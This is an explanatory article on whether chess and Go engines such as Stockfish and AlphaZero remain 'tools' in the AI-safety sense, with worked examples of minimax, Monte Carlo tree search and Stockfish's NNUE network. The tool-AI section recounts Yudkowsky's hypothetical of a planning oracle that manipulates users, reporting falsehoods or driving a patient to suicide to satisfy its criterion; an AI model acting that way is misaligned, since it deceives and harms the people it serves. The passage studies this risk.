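# Learned evaluation and learned models in game-playing search: are AlphaZero and MuZero still tools?

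## How a classical chess engine works and why it was called a tool

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and computes a move, usually with a score for the position. Charles Babbage, Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and John von Neumann all worked on machine chess, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion. For two decades afterwards, the strongest engines kept to one basic design, now known as classical, which combined the exact rules of chess, a search through possible continuations, and a function, written by people, for evaluating positions.

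Writers on AI safety have often treated such engines as tools. A tool in this sense computes an answer to a question and leaves others to decide whether to act on it, while an agent selects and takes actions in pursuit of a goal. The difference matters because many arguments about dangerous AI are about agents. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned its evaluation from games against itself. The later MuZero also replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model. Whether these programs are still tools depends on what made the older engines tools.

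### Rules and search

A classical chess engine implements the rules of chess in ordinary code. Given a position, this code lists the legal moves, produces the position that follows each one, and detects checkmate, stalemate and the other ways a game can end. It contains nothing about how to play well.

Chess has far too many lines of play for an engine to follow them all to the end, so it stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, which scores a position without searching further. By convention, a positive score favours White, and one unit is roughly the value of a pawn.

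Minimax is the method for turning the scores at the end of the search into a choice at the beginning. It assumes that White will always pick the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest. If v(s) is the evaluation of position s, the minimax value V(s) equals v(s) where the search stops, the maximum of V over the next positions where White is to move, and the minimum where Black is to move. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation gives these invented scores:

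| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4, +0.9, +0.6 | +0.4 |
| B | +0.1, +0.7, +1.2 | +0.1 |
| C | +1.5, +0.2, +0.8 | +0.2 |

The best outcome for White, +1.5, can follow move C, but Black can answer C with the reply that leads to +0.2. Move A guarantees +0.4, so minimax chooses A.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same choice after evaluating only six of the nine positions. The program evaluates all three replies to A and records that White can be sure of +0.4. The first reply to B scores +0.1, so Black can hold White to +0.1 or less. B therefore cannot beat A, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +1.5, which does not rule C out, but the second scores +0.2, so the program skips the third. In a deeper tree the program tracks two numbers: alpha, the score that White has already secured elsewhere, and beta, the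 score to which Black can already hold White. It abandons a branch as soon as alpha equals or exceeds beta.

How many evaluations this saves depends on the order of the moves. If the program examines B first, then C, then A, it has to evaluate all nine positions. If it examines A first and happens to try Black's strongest reply first each time, it needs only five. For a tree of this depth with b moves at every position, the best case is 2b − 1 evaluations instead of b², or 59 instead of 900 for thirty moves. The shorter search gives the exact value of A but only upper limits for B and C, so an engine that displays accurate scores for several moves must evaluate more positions than one that only has to find the best move.

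Real engines add a great deal to this. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, describes the version of the open-source engine Stockfish that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish ran a shallow search first and used the results to order the moves for a deeper one. It stored the positions it had already examined, so it didn't have to repeat work when different sequences of moves led to the same position. It searched checks more deeply and unpromising moves less deeply. At the start of a game it took moves from a prepared opening book, and with six pieces or fewer on the board it could look up the optimal move in a table built by exhaustive backward analysis. In the match against AlphaZero it searched about 70 million positions per second.

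Some of these additions are less safe than alpha-beta. In null-move pruning, the program lets one side pass, which chess forbids, on the assumption that passing is worse than any real move. If the side that passed still stands well, the program drops the branch. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move does harm, so a classical engine can miss a good move even though its rules are perfect. Stockfish used simple heuristics to guess when a position might be zugzwang.

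### An evaluation that people can read

Silver and colleagues write Stockfish's evaluation as v(s,w) = φ(s)ᵀw. Here φ(s) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe position s, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The formula multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Stockfish's features included material, with separate piece values for the middlegame and the endgame, as well as the squares the pieces stood on, their mobility, the pawn structure and king safety.

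In a toy version with three features, White has a knight where Black has two extra pawns, a material difference of +1 if a knight counts as three pawns. White also has five more legal moves than Black would have if it were Black's turn, and two fewer pawns sheltering the king, so φ(s) = (1, 5, −2). With weights of 1.0 for material, 0.05 for mobility and 0.4 for king safety, the score is 1.0 + 0.25 − 0.8 = +0.45. A programmer who thinks the engine gives king safety too little weight can raise the third weight to 0.6. The score then falls to +0.05, and anyone who can read the code can see why.

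The formula is reliable only in quiet positions. If the search stops just after White's queen captures a defended pawn, the material count puts White a pawn ahead, even though Black can take the queen on the next move. Stockfish therefore ran a quiescence search, which played out unresolved captures and checks before applying the formula.

People designed the features in the evaluation, but Silver and colleagues report that Stockfish's weights came from a mixture of manual and automatic tuning. Learning was used in chess evaluation well before AlphaZero. Beal and Smith, for example, had a program learn the values of the pieces from random starting points by playing itself. Such tuning still produced one number for a knight and another for a bishop, and a person could look at either and judge whether it was sensible.

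### Some terms from machine learning

AlphaZero and MuZero use neural networks, which are functions made of many layers of simple arithmetic with a large number of adjustable quantities called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time so that the outputs come closer to given targets. Unlike the weight on king safety in a classical engine, a single parameter usually has no meaning assigned by a person.

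A value is an estimate of the expected outcome from a position, and a value network computes it. A policy gives each available move a probability, and a policy network computes those probabilities. A search can use the value in place of the hand-written evaluation, and the policy to decide which moves to examine first.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program chooses an action, and its environment (in chess, the board, the rules and the opponent) determines the situation it faces next. A reward is a number that measures success. AlphaZero's reward, given at the end of each game, was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In self-play, the program makes the moves for both sides and learns from the games.

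Researchers compare players' strength by Elo rating, where only the difference between two ratings matters. Under the usual convention, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above can expect about 91 percent. Silver and colleagues print the same kind of formula with e in place of 10, which, taken literally, would give a player with a 400-point lead an expected score of only 73 percent. They also caution that top-level chess has so many draws that its ratings lie closer together than those in Go or shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

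In reinforcement learning, an "agent" is any program that chooses actions, so every engine that plays a game is an agent, even one that picks its moves at random. People debating AI safety needed a narrower definition.

### Tools and agents

LessWrong's *Tool AI*, a reference entry on a web forum about rationality and AI, credits the term "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed future AI would consist of agents. He argued that most existing software does not work as an agent. Google Maps, for example, considers possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, which the user may follow or discard. Karnofsky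 put the chess engine Rybka in the same class, along with Google Search, Siri and IBM's question-answering system Watson.

In Karnofsky's definition, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can leave out the code for acting. He wrote that such a program has no overarching "want". It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no reason to expect it to deceive anyone on purpose.

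A classical engine fits this scheme well. The legal moves are the possible actions, the rules and the search predict where they lead, the evaluation scores the results, and a few lines of code display the answer. The display step fits slightly less well, because alpha-beta search doesn't compute exact scores for the rejected moves.

It also takes very little to turn a chess engine from a tool into an agent. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an earlier exchange of emails, the programmer Jaan Tallinn argued that a simple "master" program could turn a question-answering system into an actor by repeatedly querying it and carrying out its answers. Karnofsky thought this was probably, though not definitely, right. He also noted that some tools have an "agent mode". Engine tournaments use this kind of loop. The tournament software passes the position to the engine, plays the move it returns and waits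 for the opponent. The engine's calculation need not differ from the one it performs for a grandmaster preparing at home, so whether an engine acts depends largely on the software around it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that Karnofsky had criticised, raised a different objection in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He called Karnofsky's proposal a planning oracle and argued that "show the user a plan" hides most of the difficulty. A highly capable system would need some criterion for choosing what to show, and its choices can satisfy that criterion in ways that nobody intended. In an example he adapted from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is near and certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which meets the request because it ends the disease at no cost. If the criterion rewards good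 outcomes instead of accurate predictions, the system may report something false because believing it leads to an outcome that the system scores as good.

Yudkowsky listed four components of the proposal that nobody had specified: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way of finding plans without trying all of them, and a way of explaining the result. Chess makes the first three easy because the goal is checkmate, the rules are the model, and alpha-beta with its heuristics finds the plan. Explaining the result is hard even in chess. Yudkowsky wrote that the explanation for a pawn move recommended by Deep Blue would be a search tree of billions of move sequences. He also wrote that Deep Blue's evaluation had been trained on millions of games, but Silver and colleagues describe it as one of the engines that used grandmasters' features and carefully tuned weights. His point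 about explanation holds either way, because a person can read every weight in the evaluation and still be unable to follow the reasons for a move, which are spread over the whole tree.

His worry about manipulation applies much less to a classical engine. The code that prints its score is fixed and does not choose messages for their effect on the reader. The output can still mislead. A score of 0.0 means that the engine rates the position as equal if both sides play the moves it rates best, but it does not show whether one side must find ten difficult moves in a row to stay level. Minimax does not compute which position is easier for a human to play.

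Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software mostly gives advice. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders, all without a person approving each action. These examples count against Karnofsky's prediction about how future AI would work, but not against his description of Rybka.

### Five reasons for calling an engine a tool

Nobody in this debate set out a complete case for treating chess engines as tools, but one can be assembled from five reasons found in the engines' design and in what the two sides wrote.

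1. The evaluation is readable, because people chose its features and can look up the weight of each. When a score seems wrong, they can find the responsible term and change it.
2. The search uses the exact rules. The line of play that it returns contains only legal moves, and each position in that line is the one that those moves would really produce.
3. The subject is confined to positions, legal moves and scores, with at most a clock besides. A plan that works by distracting the opponent or by getting hold of a faster computer cannot appear in the tree.
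4. The output is advisory: a move or a score, which a person or another program may use or ignore. Removing the code that plays the move leaves the calculation as it was.
5. The program is fixed and does not change through its own experience. Its developers may retune it, but they do so between versions and can test the new version before they release it.

Only the fourth reason appears in the sources in this form, as the core of Karnofsky's definition. The third and fifth appear partly in a comment below Yudkowsky's reply, which contrasts a system that does extended research and writes new programs with a chess program that has a fixed algorithm and a narrow, fixed representation of the world. The comment gives this as a reason for lower risk, not as a definition of a tool. Tallinn also came close to the third reason when he suspected that Karnofsky's imagined system might seem safe only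 because the two of them were picturing it in a narrow domain. On that view, the safety comes mostly from confining the system to that domain, and calling it a "tool" adds little. A later post, *Chess bots do not have goals*, uses the same two features to argue that even a trained chess program is not "trying to win", because after training it receives no reward for winning and does not seek out further games.

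The first two reasons are reconstructions. Karnofsky asked for transparency in general, and chess engines provided it through a readable evaluation. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, he remarked that chess programs became superhuman because people wrote the right algorithm, not because a program taught itself from the rules alone. He granted that a program could in theory teach itself this way in a domain whose rules the programmers fully understood. AlphaZero did this six years later. But Karnofsky brought up chess to argue about how general AI would be built, and he never made exact rules a condition for being a tool.

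In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and reinforcement learning both seemed to make it extremely hard to see how an algorithm reaches its results. He added that reinforcement learning might also make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, but thought it was more likely than before to be infeasible.

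## Learned evaluation with exact rules: AlphaZero

AlphaZero came out of DeepMind's work on Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Classical methods had done badly at Go because a position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had written an evaluation function good enough to make alpha-beta search effective. By 2015 the strongest Go programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time and averages the values it finds. To judge a position at the edge of the tree, these programs played out the rest of the game with quick, partly random moves and recorded the winner. Such a playout needs no evaluation function, but its result means little if the moves are poor.

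### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, added neural networks to this search but still started from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time. They improved a copy of it through self-play, then used that copy to generate games for training a value network to predict the winner. They trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game. When they used complete human games instead, the network memorised the results, because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share the same winner.

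AlphaGo scored each new position in its search by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one playout. A version without playouts still outperformed every other Go program, but the version that used both won at least 95 percent of its games against versions that used only one. The network trained on human games worked better for suggesting moves than the stronger network improved by self-play, presumably because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

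AlphaGo Zero dropped both the human games and the playouts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network that outputs both, and started it from random parameters. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The team also trained a network of the same design on expert human moves. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

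AlphaZero then dropped most of what was specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. This is not true of chess, where pawns only move forward. AlphaGo Zero had also estimated the probability of winning, whereas AlphaZero estimates the expected outcome, which accounts for draws. DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game.

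People still supplied the rules of the game, which serve the same purpose in AlphaZero's search as in a classical engine's. Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaZero preprint that the rules also determine the score of a finished game and shape the network's inputs and outputs. For chess, the input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids that show the pieces in the current position and the seven before it, along with facts such as castling rights and repetitions. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. The exact rules, one of the five reasons for calling a classical engine a tool, therefore remain unchanged in AlphaZero.

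### One search, step by step

Given a position s, the network computes (p, v) = f(s), where p is the policy and v is the estimated value of s for the player to move, from −1 to +1. For every move in its tree, the search stores the prior probability P (taken from p), the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions reached through that move.

Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree. At every position along the way, the program selects the move with the highest score:

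score = Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely, but it shrinks as the search visits them more.

Suppose that a position has three moves and that c is 1.25. After 13 simulations, the stored numbers might look like this:

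| Move | P | Q | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.787 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.775 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.451 |

For A, the second term is 1.25 × 0.7 × √13 / 11 ≈ 0.287, and adding the average of 0.50 gives 0.787. B has a better average but a much lower prior, so the program selects A by a small margin. C has no visits yet, and the program gives unvisited moves an average of 0.

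The simulation continues below A in the same way until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds this position, which is called expansion, and runs the network once to evaluate it. The network's p provides the priors for the moves from the new position, and its v replaces AlphaGo's playout. If the game has ended there, the program uses the exact result from the rules instead.

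In the last step, backup, the program carries the new value back up the path and updates N and Q for every move. Because v is from the point of view of the player to move, the sign changes at each level. Suppose the new position is worth 0.2 to the player choosing among A, B and C. A now has 11 visits, and its average falls from 0.50 to 5.2 / 11, or 0.473. Its score drops to 0.746, while B's rises to 0.784 because the total number of visits has gone up, so the next simulation goes to B.

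If the averages of A and B then stayed the same, C would get its first visit only after the other two had 31 between them. After 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used for each move in training, B would have roughly 525 visits, A 270 and C 5 (assuming C's few visits also averaged 0). The search would therefore favor B, even though the network initially gave A a probability of 70 percent.

In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. This move usually has a high average too, but the count is harder to distort, since one bad estimate can skew the average of a move with only two visits. In training, the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, at least early in each game, so that it doesn't keep playing the same game.

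In the real program, c increases with N, the number of visits to the position. Charles University's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), part of a course on reinforcement learning, gives c as log((1 + N + 19,652) / 19,652) + 1.25. This is 1.25 at 13 visits, 1.29 at 800 and about 5.2 at a million, so a long search spreads its visits more widely than a short one. According to the lecture, DeepMind published no experiments supporting these constants, and the reason for departing from the standard exploration formula is not obvious.

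AlphaZero's search also averages the values at the end of each line, whereas minimax assumes each side picks its best move. In the earlier alpha-beta example, White's third move allowed replies worth +1.5, +0.2 and +0.8, and minimax valued it at +0.2, Black's best reply. A plain average would give +0.83, far too optimistic for White. MCTS gets closer to minimax as the search continues, because at Black's turn the selection rule favours replies that are good for Black. If 90 visits out of 100 go to the reply worth +0.2 and five to each of the others, the average is about +0.3.

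Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network. A network can make large, isolated errors, and minimax tends to carry the largest of them to the top of the tree, while averaging over many positions tends to cancel them out. This would help explain why earlier alpha-beta programs with neural networks had not kept up with programs with faster handwritten evaluations, but the preprint includes no experiment that isolates the effect.

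### How the search and the network improve each other

For every position in a self-play game, AlphaZero stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and the final outcome z for the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this quantity, known as the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If v was 0.5 and the player went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25. One game is weak evidence of a position's value, but the network is trained on millions of games, and the estimate that minimises the squared error over many similar positions is their average outcome. For example, six wins, three draws and one loss would move v towards 0.5.

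The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the search result, π. In the example above, p was 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and after 800 simulations π would be about 0.34, 0.65 and 0.01, which makes the term 1.19. For this π, its minimum is 0.69, when p equals π, so training raises the probability of B and lowers the other two. The third term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Its c is a small constant unrelated to the c in the selection rule.

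The search improves the network because π is usually a better guide to the best move than p. The search examines what happens several moves later, which the network has to estimate from the position alone. In a tournament reported by Silver and colleagues, the full AlphaGo Zero program reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move. The same network without search, always playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. Training on π enables the network to reproduce part of what the search found in a single step.

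The improved network gives the next search better priors, which direct simulations to better moves, and better values, which make the averages more accurate. That search produces a better π, and the stronger play leads to outcomes that are more informative about each position. This alternation between search and training is known as policy iteration. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the current best network before it could generate training games. AlphaZero has no such test and always generates training games with the latest parameters.

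Nothing guarantees that each round is an improvement. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) point out in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that the search needs accurate values for the positions in its tree, and if these are wrong, it can recommend a worse move than the network alone would have. They also note that every self-play game begins from the starting position and the program varies its moves at random only near the beginning, so it explores positions deeper in the game less thoroughly. AlphaZero partly compensates by mixing noise into the priors of the moves in the current position, with a weight of 25 percent. A move with a prior of 0.1 and a noise value of 0.5 starts the search with a prior of 0.2, so it is more likely to be visited, though the search can still reject it.

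### The outcome and the estimate

Both z and v are numbers between −1 and +1. People set the possible values of the outcome z in the rules, but the network computes the estimate v, and nobody chose its value for any position.

In defining z, people added somewhat to the rules of the games. They counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws, according to the preprint. *Alphazero news*, a TalkChess forum discussion in which a DeepMind developer answered questions, quotes the published pseudocode's limit of 512 moves. For training in Go, DeepMind used a scoring system that a computer can apply to any final position, because human scoring is poorly defined if a game stops before the borders are settled.

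In AlphaGo Zero, the value estimate also influenced the outcome of games. To save computing time, the program resigned self-play games that its search rated as clearly lost, so a learned value decided the winner. A program that resigned too readily might never learn that such positions could be saved. The team therefore had it play 10 percent of games to the end regardless, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5 percent of resignations would be in games it could have won.

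In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues distinguish the value of a position under perfect play from its expected outcome when both sides follow a given policy. AlphaZero's v estimates the second, because self-play provides data only on that. If AlphaZero overlooks the same defence whichever side it is playing, the attack will keep succeeding in training. A high v will then be accurate for those games but too high for perfect play, even though the rules scored every game correctly.

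A single number is also ambiguous, because a v of 0 can mean either a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program built on the AlphaZero method, separates the two cases. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, its network gives separate scores for win, draw and loss.

People wrote both the rules that decide who has won and the features used to evaluate unfinished games in Stockfish, but only the rules in AlphaZero, so the first of the five reasons, a readable evaluation, no longer holds. Announcing the full results in *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) remarked that the program seems to value material less than chess players usually do and gives up pieces for advantages that appear only much later. A programmer who thought it undervalued material would have no explicit knight value to raise. Indirect remedies, such as further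 training or different training games, could also change the evaluation of other positions.

Former world champion Garry Kasparov wrote, in an editorial quoted by ChessBase, that AlphaZero shows that "machines can be the experts, not merely expert tools". He was using "tool" in a different sense from Karnofsky. Kasparov was writing about where a program's chess knowledge comes from, since he thought that conventional programs reflect their programmers' priorities. Karnofsky's definition concerns what a program does with its answer, and AlphaZero returns a move, as Stockfish does.

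### The matches with Stockfish

For chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours and played 44 million games against itself. In tests at one second per move, it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. DeepMind then ran a 100-game match between the two, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 of its 50 games with White but only three with Black.

Chess programmers and grandmasters objected to the match conditions. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers quoted Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad wrote that the fixed limit of one minute per move prevented Stockfish from spending extra time at critical moments, as it normally does. He added that the version used was a year old, ran with more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. He expected that normal conditions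 would have produced many more draws.

In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, a report on the same website, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had to play without an opening book. He thought a book would have reduced the margin without changing the winner.

Other complaints concerned hardware. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks and did not sell. Romstad also considered the "4 hours of learning" highly misleading. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games, so four hours amount to more than two years on a single chip. Romstad added that AlphaZero, too, could have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it.

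DeepMind's full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2018. It reported a new match under different conditions. The figures for memory and endgame tables come from ChessBase.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
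| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores, as in the engine championship |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB, plus endgame tables |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80 thousand | 60 thousand |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

AlphaZero won again, but its score fell from 64 percent to just over 57 percent. Under the usual Elo formula, that cuts its lead from about 100 points to about 50. Draws rose from 72 to 84 percent of the games, as Romstad had predicted. The fairer conditions seem to have cut AlphaZero's lead by about half, although ChessBase called the result roughly the same as before.

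Additional matches addressed the remaining complaints about Stockfish's settings. AlphaZero beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and, without using an opening book, beat a variant that had a strong one. It also won a match that began from the opening positions of the 2016 engine championship, and it defeated Stockfish from each of the common human openings that the team tried. It won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. These results make it unlikely that AlphaZero won only because Stockfish was badly configured.

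The hardware question is harder to settle. Silver and colleagues ran each program on the kind of machine it was designed for, since Stockfish cannot use TPUs. They estimated that each of AlphaZero's four chips was about as fast as a Titan V, a commercially available graphics processor, but cautioned that the two designs are not directly comparable. This rebuts the complaint that AlphaZero needed a supercomputer to play, but training it still cost far more than hobbyists could afford.

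The matches also compared complete systems, which differed in evaluation, search and hardware. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero makes up for searching fewer positions by using its network to concentrate on the most promising lines. They also infer from its long-term sacrifices that it judges positions more flexibly than earlier programs. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither match measured how much of the lead came from the learned evaluation. Measuring this would require two engines with the same search and hardware, one with a handwritten evaluation and one with a learned one.

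## Neural evaluation inside Stockfish

Stockfish's developers ran almost exactly this comparison in the summer of 2020. They had added a small neural network to the engine as an alternative to the handwritten evaluation, and they played the two versions against each other with the same rules, alpha-beta search and processors. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the version with the network won 24,193 of 60,000 very fast games and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo points. In another 40,000 games, with twice the time and eight threads, the lead was about 89 points.

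These figures show that a learned evaluation can beat a very good handwritten one without MCTS or special chips. They don't explain AlphaZero's lead, because its network is far larger and works differently. They also bear on whether Stockfish is still a tool. It is the same kind of program as Rybka, Karnofsky's example of a tool, but since 2020 its developers have gradually removed the readable evaluation that was the first of the five reasons.

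### A network built for fast search

The network, NNUE (the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network"), comes from computer shogi. Nasu (2018) proposed it in *EUNN*, a document written for that year's World Computer Shogi Championship. Most top shogi programs already used learned linear evaluations, which assigned a weight to each arrangement of three pieces and added up the weights of those on the board. After a move, the program only had to subtract the weights that no longer applied and add the new ones. But a plain sum cannot represent that an arrangement helps in one situation and is useless in another.

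Neural networks can express this, and some shogi programmers had tried the kind that had succeeded in Go. Those networks generally needed graphics processors and had to evaluate positions in batches to be fast. Batching suits alpha-beta search badly, because the score of one position often makes it unnecessary to look at the next. Nasu's network runs on an ordinary processor and evaluates one position at a time. He chose its size so that a program could search about as many positions per second as with a linear evaluation.

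cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes an early chess version. It has two sets of inputs, one for each king, and every input is either 0 or 1. An input is 1 if that king is on a particular square and a particular piece is on another, for example "king on e1, own knight on g1". There are 64 squares for the king and 640 combinations of piece and square, which makes 40,960 inputs per set. Another 64, apparently left over from shogi, are never used. At most 30 inputs in a set can be 1 at the same time, since there are at most 30 pieces on the board besides the kings.

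From each set, the first layer computes 256 sums. Every input has its own list of 256 weights, W(j), and the layer adds together the lists of the inputs that are 1, plus a constant. After a move, the program can update the sums, v, instead of computing them again:

v(after) = v(before) − ΣW(j) for inputs that changed to 0 + ΣW(j) for inputs that changed to 1

Suppose White begins the game by moving a knight from g1 to f3:

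| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White's set: king e1, own knight g1 | 1 | 0 |
| White's set: king e1, own knight f3 | 0 | 1 |
| White's set: king e1, own pawn e2 | 1 | 1 |
| Black's set: king e8, enemy knight g1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black's set: king e8, enemy knight f3 | 0 | 1 |

Two inputs change in each set. The inputs for the other 29 pieces stay at 1, and the tens of thousands of remaining inputs stay at 0. If one of White's 256 sums was 37, and the knight's weight in that sum is 4 on g1 and 9 on f3, the new sum is 37 − 4 + 9 = 42. Updating all 256 sums takes 512 additions and subtractions. Recalculating them from all 30 pieces would take 7,680 additions, and multiplying every input, including the zeros, by its weights would take about 10.5 million operations.

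A capture changes a third input, the one for the captured piece. King moves take more computation. Every input in White's set includes the square of White's king, so when that king moves, the program must recompute the set's sums from scratch. Black's set does not include White's king, so the move changes that set only if the king captures a piece or castles, which also moves a rook.

The program replaces any sum below 0 with 0 and any sum above 127 with 127. This clipping lets the effect of one piece depend on the others. The program then puts the 256 numbers for the player to move before the 256 for the opponent and passes them through two layers of 32 numbers each to produce a single score. These later layers have about 17,500 parameters, few enough to recompute for every position. Their weights are 8-bit integers, and a modern processor can multiply many of these at once.

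Even so, the network roughly halved Stockfish's speed, from about 100 million positions per second to 50 million, according to cp4space. Both versions had the same time on the clock, so the 93-point gain already accounts for the slowdown.

The network's inputs leave out some relevant facts, such as castling rights and whether a pawn can be captured en passant. cp4space considers this acceptable because the network only supplies a rough score at the end of each line. The search still applies the exact rules, so the omission doesn't affect the second of the five reasons.

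### Where the training targets come from

AlphaZero's value network learned from the results of finished games, whereas the first Stockfish networks learned from the scores of engine searches. The developers had an engine search millions of positions to a moderate depth, then trained the network to predict each search's score from the position alone. According to cp4space, the scores came from the classical version of Stockfish, so the first network learned from the handwritten evaluation it would replace.

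It could still improve on that evaluation, because a search score accounts for what happens several moves later. If material is level but the search finds that White wins a pawn by force, the target is about +1, and training raises the network's score for similar positions. The improved engine can then produce better scores for training the next network. AlphaZero's policy network improves similarly, by learning to predict the outcome of a search.

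Game results can also be part of the target. Sobczyk (2022), in *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, a guide to Stockfish's training program, describes a setting called lambda, or λ:

target = λ · search score + (1 − λ) · game result

Suppose that λ is 0.75, the search score corresponds to an expected result of 0.7 for White, and the game was a draw, which counts as 0.5. The target is then 0.65. At λ = 0 the network learns only from game results, as AlphaZero's value network does. The sample command in the guide sets λ to 1, so the network learns only from search scores. Both sources are imperfect, because a game's result can change with a blunder forty moves later that has little to do with the position, and a search score repeats the errors of the engine that computed it.

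Sobczyk also notes that the networks handle positions with tactical captures badly "for some reason", and that training on such positions makes the networks worse. The training program therefore skips positions where the best move is a capture. The handwritten evaluation had a similar limitation, which is why Stockfish played out captures before applying it.

From 2021, many of the scores came from the AlphaZero-style engine Leela Chess Zero. That June, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had begun using a network trained on Leela's openly licensed data. Stockfish 14, released a month later, combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. For the current version, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish's evaluation is therefore largely a small,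 fast approximation of a network that learned chess through self-play.

### From an option to the only evaluation

The network entered the development version of Stockfish on 6 August 2020, switched off by default. Stockfish 12, released that September, used it by default but kept the handwritten evaluation as an alternative. Doggers reported an estimated gain of 130 Elo points over Stockfish 11, the last release with only the handwritten evaluation. Even without a network, Stockfish 11 was already 150 points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero in 2017.

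The developers deleted the handwritten evaluation in July 2023. According to *Remove classical evaluation*, the note accompanying the change, it made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code, but the program used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, inaccurate score was good enough. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered Stockfish's strength by about two Elo points. The developers had kept the code partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network, but this had not worked.

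Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first official release without the handcrafted evaluation. It also added a second, smaller network for positions that are easily decided. According to Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*, the handcrafted evaluation is about 250 Elo points weaker than the neural one.

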